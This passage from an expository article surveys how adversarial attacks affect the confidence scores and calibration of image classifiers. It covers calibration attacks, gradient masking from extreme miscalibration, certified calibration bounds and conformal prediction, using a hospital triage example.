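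The robust ImageNet network's miscalibration seems to be the repairable kind, because raising its confidence removed about nine tenths of its calibration error. This evidence is indirect, because Emde and colleagues raised the confidence by altering the images, which can affect each answer differently, rather than by changing the temperature. Still, it suggests that most of the error came from confidence that was consistently too low. The CIFAR-10 result is harder to interpret, since the remaining calibration error of 11.92% could mean that the attack raised confidence too little, too much or unevenly.

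Temperature scaling also does little to separate right answers from wrong ones. With two classes it never changes which of two answers has the higher confidence, and with more classes it usually changes the order only slightly. The separation scores of 0.933 for the standard WideResNet and 0.885 for the ReLU version with adversarial training would therefore stay roughly the same. For a user with enough labelled images to fit a temperature, the difference between these scores matters more than the two networks' original ECEs.

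The temperature has to be fitted to images like the user's own. Qin and colleagues cite Snoek and colleagues (2019), who found that improvements in calibration on familiar data usually don't carry over to data from a different source. A temperature that a hospital fits to its own X-rays may not work in another clinic, even if the network's answers there are just as stable.

### When extreme confidence looks like robustness

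Miscalibration can also make a fragile network seem robust. A very low temperature can stop an attack from finding the decision boundary, even though it doesn't move the boundary.

With two classes, the cross-entropy loss is log(1 + e^(−m)), where m is the correct class's logit minus the other one. Its slope with respect to m is −(1 − p), where p is the probability of the correct class. For logits of 2 and 0, the slope is about −0.12, so an attacker can see that reducing m raises the loss. Dividing the logits by a temperature of 0.01 makes them 200 and 0, and 1 − p is then about 10⁻⁸⁷. The smallest positive number in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic is about 10⁻⁴⁵, so the computer rounds the slope to zero.

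PGD in the ℓ∞ norm uses only the sign of the gradient, so it can still follow a very small gradient. If the gradient is exactly zero, which is a form of gradient masking, the attack stays at its starting point and the classifier's answer counts as robust even if the decision boundary is very close.

Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024) describe this problem for text classifiers in *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*. An attacker typically replaces words in the text and keeps the replacements that lower the classifier's confidence in the correct class. If the confidence stays at 100% after almost every replacement, the attacker can't tell which ones to keep. Raina and colleagues found that the miscalibration can be deliberate or accidental, and that an attacker can overcome it by adjusting the temperature before searching.

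The same remedy works for images. An attacker who knows the network can divide its logits by 100 before calculating the loss, which restores the useful slope along with the logits of 2 and 0. Any altered image that fools the rescaled network also fools the original, because both have the same boundary. AutoAttack instead avoids the problem by using its difference of logits ratio.

Weak attacks can make comparisons of calibration and robustness misleading even when extreme confidence isn't the obvious cause. Hesse and colleagues tested 19 networks trained with a long modern recipe that includes a different loss and heavier data augmentation. These networks had a lower calibration error than their standard counterparts and kept 47% of their clean accuracy under single-step attacks and PGD, compared with 12% for the standard ones. Hesse and colleagues suggest that the recipe moved the decision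 boundaries further from the images. But under AutoAttack, the networks kept only 5%, compared with 3% for the standard ones. Someone who used only the weaker attacks might have concluded that the recipe made networks both much more robust and better calibrated.

Researchers can check whether extreme confidence affects an attack's results by repeating the attack at several temperatures. Temperature does not change the true robust accuracy, so if the measured values differ, the lowest is the closest to the true value.

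## Confidence scores under attack

Suppose a hospital sends a scan to a doctor whenever its classifier is less than 90% confident. The classifier labels a diseased scan "healthy" with 65% confidence, so a doctor will look at it and may catch the mistake. If someone alters the scan slightly and raises the confidence to 95%, no doctor will look at it. The attack doesn't affect robust accuracy, because the label was already wrong.

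A certificate for the label doesn't prevent an attacker from changing the confidence. In the toy classifier with score 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 5, an attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of 1 can't reach the decision boundary from the point (3, 1), but she can lower the score from 8 to 1 and the confidence from 99.97% to 73%. With ten classes, the top class needs only slightly more than 10% confidence to stay on top, so a guarantee about the label allows almost any confidence.

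### Calibration attacks

A calibration attack alters images within a perturbation budget so that the labels stay the same but the confidence no longer matches the accuracy. *Calibration Attacks* (Obadinma, Zhu and Guo, 2024) distinguishes four forms. An underconfidence attack lowers the confidence on every image, and an overconfidence attack raises it. A maximum miscalibration attack lowers confidence in correct answers and raises it in wrong ones. A random confidence attack picks a random target for each image, so the scores look plausible but are a poor guide to accuracy.

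An attacker could use the first form to flood the hospital's doctors with scans that don't need checking. Emde and colleagues add that operators of safety-critical systems often monitor calibration and may withdraw a model if its calibration suddenly gets worse. An attacker could therefore put a system out of service without causing any misclassification.

In theory, maximum miscalibration can raise the ECE, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, almost to 100%. With K classes, the confidence of a correct answer can fall to about 1/K before the label changes, and the confidence of a wrong answer can rise to 1. If a share q of the answers is correct, the ECE is then

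q · (1 − 1/K) + (1 − q) · 1 = 1 − q/K.

If an attacker changes a classifier's confidence scores but not its predicted labels, the calibration error (the average gap between confidence and accuracy) can reach at most 91% for a classifier with ten classes and 90% accuracy. To reach this maximum, the attacker has to know which predictions are correct. Without the true labels, she can raise all the scores or lower them all, but she can't choose the more harmful direction for each image.

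### Standard and robust networks compared

Emde and colleagues tested four attacks that raise or lower the probability of either the true class or the predicted class without changing the label. The table shows the ECE in percent for the same networks they compared on unaltered images. The budget was 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 2/255 for ImageNet.

| Attack | Standard, CIFAR-10 | Robust, CIFAR-10 | Standard, ImageNet | Robust, ImageNet |
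|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.06 | 20.69 | 3.70 | 9.03 |
| Raise true class | 2.49 | 21.84 | 1.06 | 7.36 |
| Lower true class | 18.79 | 23.51 | 47.23 | 11.62 |
| Raise predicted class | 5.19 | 11.92 | 23.72 | 0.91 |
| Lower predicted class | 11.87 | 25.59 | 25.17 | 13.54 |

Lowering the true class's probability does the most damage to the standard networks. This attack lowers confidence in correct answers and can raise confidence in wrong ones, because some of the probability taken from the true class can go to the wrong answer. It therefore works much like the maximum miscalibration attack.

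An attack that raises the standard ImageNet network's confidence in its predicted class gives it an expected calibration error (ECE) of 23.72%, roughly what it would have if it were almost 100% confident in every answer. Under this attack, a hospital that sent only low-confidence cases to a doctor would send almost none.

Adversarial training helped a great deal on ImageNet, where the worst attack raised the robust network's ECE by 4.5 points and the standard network's by 43.5. On CIFAR-10 the robust network's ECE also rose less, by 4.9 points compared with 15.7, but it was already 20.69% without any attack, which was higher than the standard network's ECE under the worst attack.

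### Attacks without gradients, and defences

Obadinma and colleagues adapted Square Attack, which doesn't need the network's gradients, and tried it on a ResNet-50 with 88.1% accuracy on CIFAR-100. Their maximum miscalibration attack raised the network's expected calibration error (ECE) from 5.2% to 60.6%, with an average of 73 queries per image. On images of German traffic signs, the ECE of another ResNet-50 rose from 1.9% to 41.9%. The perturbation budget of 0.05 is almost 13 brightness steps, more than the usual eight for CIFAR-10, though Obadinma and colleagues describe it as low.

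The overconfidence attack raised the CIFAR-100 network's average confidence to 99.6% but its ECE only to 12.4%, because confidence can't exceed accuracy by much when accuracy is high. This small rise in ECE understates the harm to the hospital, because the errors that lead to missed diagnoses now have high confidence. Lowering confidence was easier than raising it. For images that started near 90% confidence, lowering it by 10 points took an average of 8.5 queries, while raising it by 10 points took 36.5.

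Programs that detect altered images were less reliable against these attacks. On CIFAR-100, one detector separated images altered by the ordinary Square Attack from clean ones with a score of 0.90, where 0.5 is chance. Its score fell to 0.54 for the underconfidence version. On traffic signs, however, the detectors still scored between 0.87 and 0.99 against the gradient-based maximum miscalibration attack.

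The team then tested defences against maximum miscalibration. These included temperature scaling and other ways of correcting confidence, adversarial training, and three leading CIFAR-100 models from RobustBench. The team also proposed two defences: compression scaling, which moves low confidence scores into a higher and narrower range, and adversarial training on calibration attacks. Compression scaling did best overall, but Obadinma and colleagues conclude that the defences still have significant limitations.

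Compression scaling assumes that the classifier is accurate, so low confidence more likely comes from an attack than from a difficult image. This can bring average confidence back towards accuracy, but it also raises the confidence of answers that really are doubtful. Scans that the hospital's 90% threshold was meant to catch might then score above it.

### Whether robustness to misclassification protects confidence

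Ledda, Scodeller and colleagues at the universities of Cagliari and Genoa are more optimistic in *On the robustness of adversarial training against uncertainty attacks*. They argue that a defence against misclassification also protects uncertainty estimates, so these need no separate defence. They support this with a theoretical argument and tests on 23 robust models from RobustBench.

The theory covers two classes. Suppose that images of a certain kind belong to class A with probability z. Standard training would ideally teach the network to report z. If an attacker can shift the reported probability by β, the best response in adversarial training is to report

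z − β(2z − 1).

With z = 0.9 and β = 0.2, the network's confidence is 0.74, which is 16 percentage points too low. Ledda and colleagues argue that this makes overconfidence attacks harder, because the attacker has to raise the confidence more to reach a given level. Underconfidence attacks are also harder, because confidence is lowest at the decision boundary and adversarial training keeps the boundary away. They acknowledge that the theory assumes training reaches an equilibrium. The toy classifier also shows that confidence can fall a long way before an image reaches the boundary.

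They used PGD with 150 steps to push confidence down or up on 8,000 images from each of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, at 8/255 and 4/255. They measured signed calibration error, which is accuracy minus confidence, averaged over groups of answers. A positive value means underconfidence. The table shows averages of their results in percentage points.

| Robust models | No attack | Confidence pushed down | Confidence pushed up |
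|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (15 models) | 19 | 28 | 9 |
| ImageNet, Swin and ConvNeXt (4) | 17 | 27 | 3 |
| ImageNet, ResNet (4) | 6 | 18 | −19 |

The CIFAR-10 models and the newer ImageNet models were so underconfident that the overconfidence attack brought their average confidence closer to their accuracy. Emde and colleagues saw the same effect when they raised the confidence of their robust networks. The four ResNets were less underconfident to begin with, and the attack made them overconfident by an average of 19 points. One of them had an average confidence almost equal to its accuracy before the attack and was overconfident by 28 points after it.

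Ledda and colleagues also measured each model's uncertainty span, the difference between the highest and lowest entropy an attacker can produce for an image. Entropy is −Σ p log p over the classes, which is 0 when one class has all the probability and 2.30 when ten classes share it equally. On CIFAR-10, the average spans ran from 0.34 to 0.92, excluding one model whose result was doubtful because its gradients were unreliable. More robust models tended to have smaller spans, but the relationship was loose, and two models with about 63% to 64% robust accuracy had spans of 0.47 and 0.92.

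Confidence can be wrong even when the span is small. The model with a span of 0.34 was underconfident by 39 points without any attack, the most of the 23 models. A very high temperature would shrink any network's span almost to zero, but it would also make the network's confidence useless.

The papers' results conflict less than their conclusions do. Emde and colleagues and Obadinma and colleagues require the label to stay the same, while Ledda and colleagues allow it to change. The attacks in Ledda and colleagues also push confidence in the same direction on every image. An attacker who raised confidence on errors and lowered it on correct answers could do more harm, and the signed error might not show it, because the two changes can cancel. Ledda and colleagues also tested no classifier with standard training. They compared robust and standard networks only for labelling each pixel of an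 image, where the average span was 0.25 for the robust network and 2.64 for the standard one, but those two networks also had different architectures.

All three studies are consistent with adversarial training limiting how far an attacker can move confidence, at least compared with standard training. They don't support the idea that it makes a separate defence unnecessary, since attacks still moved the signed error of robust models by around ten points or more in either direction. Part of the protection also comes from underconfidence, which a user would want to correct. Suppose the gap between two logits is 1 and an attacker can change it by 0.5 either way, so confidence can range from 62% to 82%. Correcting the underconfidence with a temperature of 0.5 doubles both the gap and the attacker's changes, so the range becomes 73% to 95% and the attacker can now get past the hospital's 90% threshold.

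### Certified calibration

Emde and colleagues also tried to prove limits on miscalibration. They started from randomized smoothing, which Kumar and colleagues extended in 2020 to prove lower and upper bounds on the confidence within the certified radius.

With these bounds, the worst-case Brier score (the average squared gap between confidence and correctness) has a simple formula. A certified label can't change, so a correct answer stays correct and a wrong one stays wrong. The score is therefore highest when every correct answer has its lowest possible confidence and every wrong answer its highest:

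worst-case Brier score = (1/N) · [ Σ over correct answers (1 − l)² + Σ over wrong answers u² ].

Here is the calculation for three made-up predictions.

| Prediction | Confidence | Bounds | Squared gap now | Worst squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, correct | 0.90 | 0.70 to 0.95 | 0.01 | 0.30² = 0.09 |
| B, correct | 0.85 | 0.65 to 0.90 | 0.0225 | 0.35² = 0.1225 |
| C, wrong | 0.65 | 0.55 to 0.75 | 0.4225 | 0.75² = 0.5625 |

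The Brier score is 0.152 without an attack, and no attack within the radius can raise it above 0.258.

The ECE has no such formula, because it averages confidence and accuracy within each confidence group before taking the gap between them. Suppose the groups are 40% to 60%, 60% to 80% and 80% to 100%. The confidences that give the worst Brier score (0.70, 0.65 and 0.75) all fall in the middle group. Average confidence there is 70% and accuracy is 67%, so the ECE is only 3.3%, compared with 30% without an attack. The attacker can raise the ECE by lowering the confidence of the wrong answer to 0.59, which puts that answer alone in the lowest group. The ECE is then (0.30 + 0.35 + 0.59)/3, or 41%.

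To find the worst case, we therefore have to choose both a group and a confidence for every prediction. With 2,000 predictions, there are far too many combinations to check, so Emde and colleagues write the task as an optimisation problem and solve it approximately. Their method found higher values than two alternatives but may still miss the maximum, so the result is an estimate rather than a proof.

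On CIFAR-10, the estimated worst-case ECE of the best adversarially trained models was 10.9% at an ℓ2 radius of 0.05 and 49.3% at 0.5. Emde and colleagues then trained these models further on images altered to worsen calibration. This lowered the error at 0.5 to 41.3% without sacrificing certified accuracy, but hardly changed the error at 0.05. Users still can't rule out that attacks within a radius of 0.5 would put confidence scores off by about 40 percentage points on average. On ImageNet, the extra training improved worst-case ECE by only one or two points.

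### Bounds for medical images

Fillioux, Christodoulidis and colleagues (2026), in *CalCErt*, propose a cheaper bound that works on an existing network without smoothing or retraining. For each confidence group, the gap between confidence and accuracy under attack is supposed to be at most

gap on clean images + s + L · R,

where s allows for the small number of images in the group, R is the attacker's ℓ2 budget, and L is the steepest rate at which confidence changes around any image in the group. Suppose the gap on clean images is 5 points, the group has 200 images and L is 1. With the settings in the paper, s is 9.6 points and L · R is 10 points, so the bound is 24.6 points.

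The tests of CalCErt covered 11 medical image tasks, including blood cells, skin lesions and retinal scans, with an ℓ2 budget of R = 0.1, a fifth of the usual budget for CIFAR-10. On the eight tasks whose test images resembled the earlier ones, the bound held in 90% to 99% of the groups for vision transformers. Bounds taken directly from the errors on noisy or attacked images held in fewer than half. On the other three tasks, where the test images differed from the earlier ones, CalCErt did worse, and with a ResNet-18 its bound held in only 23% to 57% of groups.

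Unlike the certificates for labels, the bound isn't a proof. Fillioux and colleagues estimate L from the gradient at each image, but confidence can change faster a short distance away. The term s covers chance differences between samples, not the systematic drop in accuracy caused by an attack that changes labels. The bounds are also loose. For the two smaller transformers, they differed from the measured gap by an average of 32 to 50 points on the eight familiar tasks. A hospital would learn little from a guarantee that a classifier's confidence is off by at most 50 points when the real figure is 10.

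### Sets of classes with a coverage guarantee

Conformal prediction gives the user a set of classes instead of one class with a confidence score. The usual version, split conformal prediction, works as follows for a target of 90%:

1. Set aside labelled images that the network hasn't trained on, say 99 of them.
2. Give each image a score of 1 minus the network's probability for the true class.
3. Sort the scores and take the 90th smallest, say 0.8.
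4. For a new image, return every class with a probability of at least 1 − 0.8, or 20%.

If a photograph gets 67% for cat, 24% for dog and 9% for frog, the set contains cat and dog. On average, at least 90% of such sets contain the true class. This holds even if the network is inaccurate or badly calibrated, though a poor network produces larger sets. The hospital could send a scan to a doctor whenever its set contains more than one diagnosis.

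The guarantee requires the new images to be exchangeable with the ones set aside, which roughly means that they come from the same source in the same way. An attack violates this requirement. Suppose the photograph really shows a dog, and someone alters it so that the probability of dog falls from 24% to 15%. The classifier's label is still "cat", but the prediction set now contains only cat, so it looks more certain than before even though it no longer includes the right answer.

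Qian and Xing (2025), in *Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks*, study a simple remedy, attacking the set-aside images before calculating the threshold. If the threshold falls from 20% to 12%, the set includes dog again. When the set-aside and new images are attacked in the same way and with the same strength, they are exchangeable and the guarantee holds again. If the attack on the new images is stronger, too few sets contain the true class, and if it is weaker, the sets are larger than necessary.

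Nobody knows in advance how strong a real attack will be, so Qian and Xing study the range of attack strengths over which coverage stays close to the target. In their theory, preparing for a stronger attack moves this range upwards without changing its width, but in their experiments the range also became wider. The theory assumes very small perturbations, which may explain the difference.

They also found that adversarial training made the sets substantially smaller on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, MNIST and TinyImageNet, another collection of photographs. A standard network under attack often gives the true class almost no probability, so the threshold has to be low enough that many wrong classes also enter the set. An adversarially trained network gives the true class more probability, so the threshold can be higher. Robustness helps the user here because a set of two diagnoses is far more useful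 to her than a set of eight.

The comparison used only single-step attacks for training, setting the threshold and testing, so the networks may still be vulnerable to multi-step attacks. Under a multi-step attack such as PGD, even with the same perturbation limit, the new images would also no longer match the held-out images used to set the threshold, and coverage could fall well below 90%.
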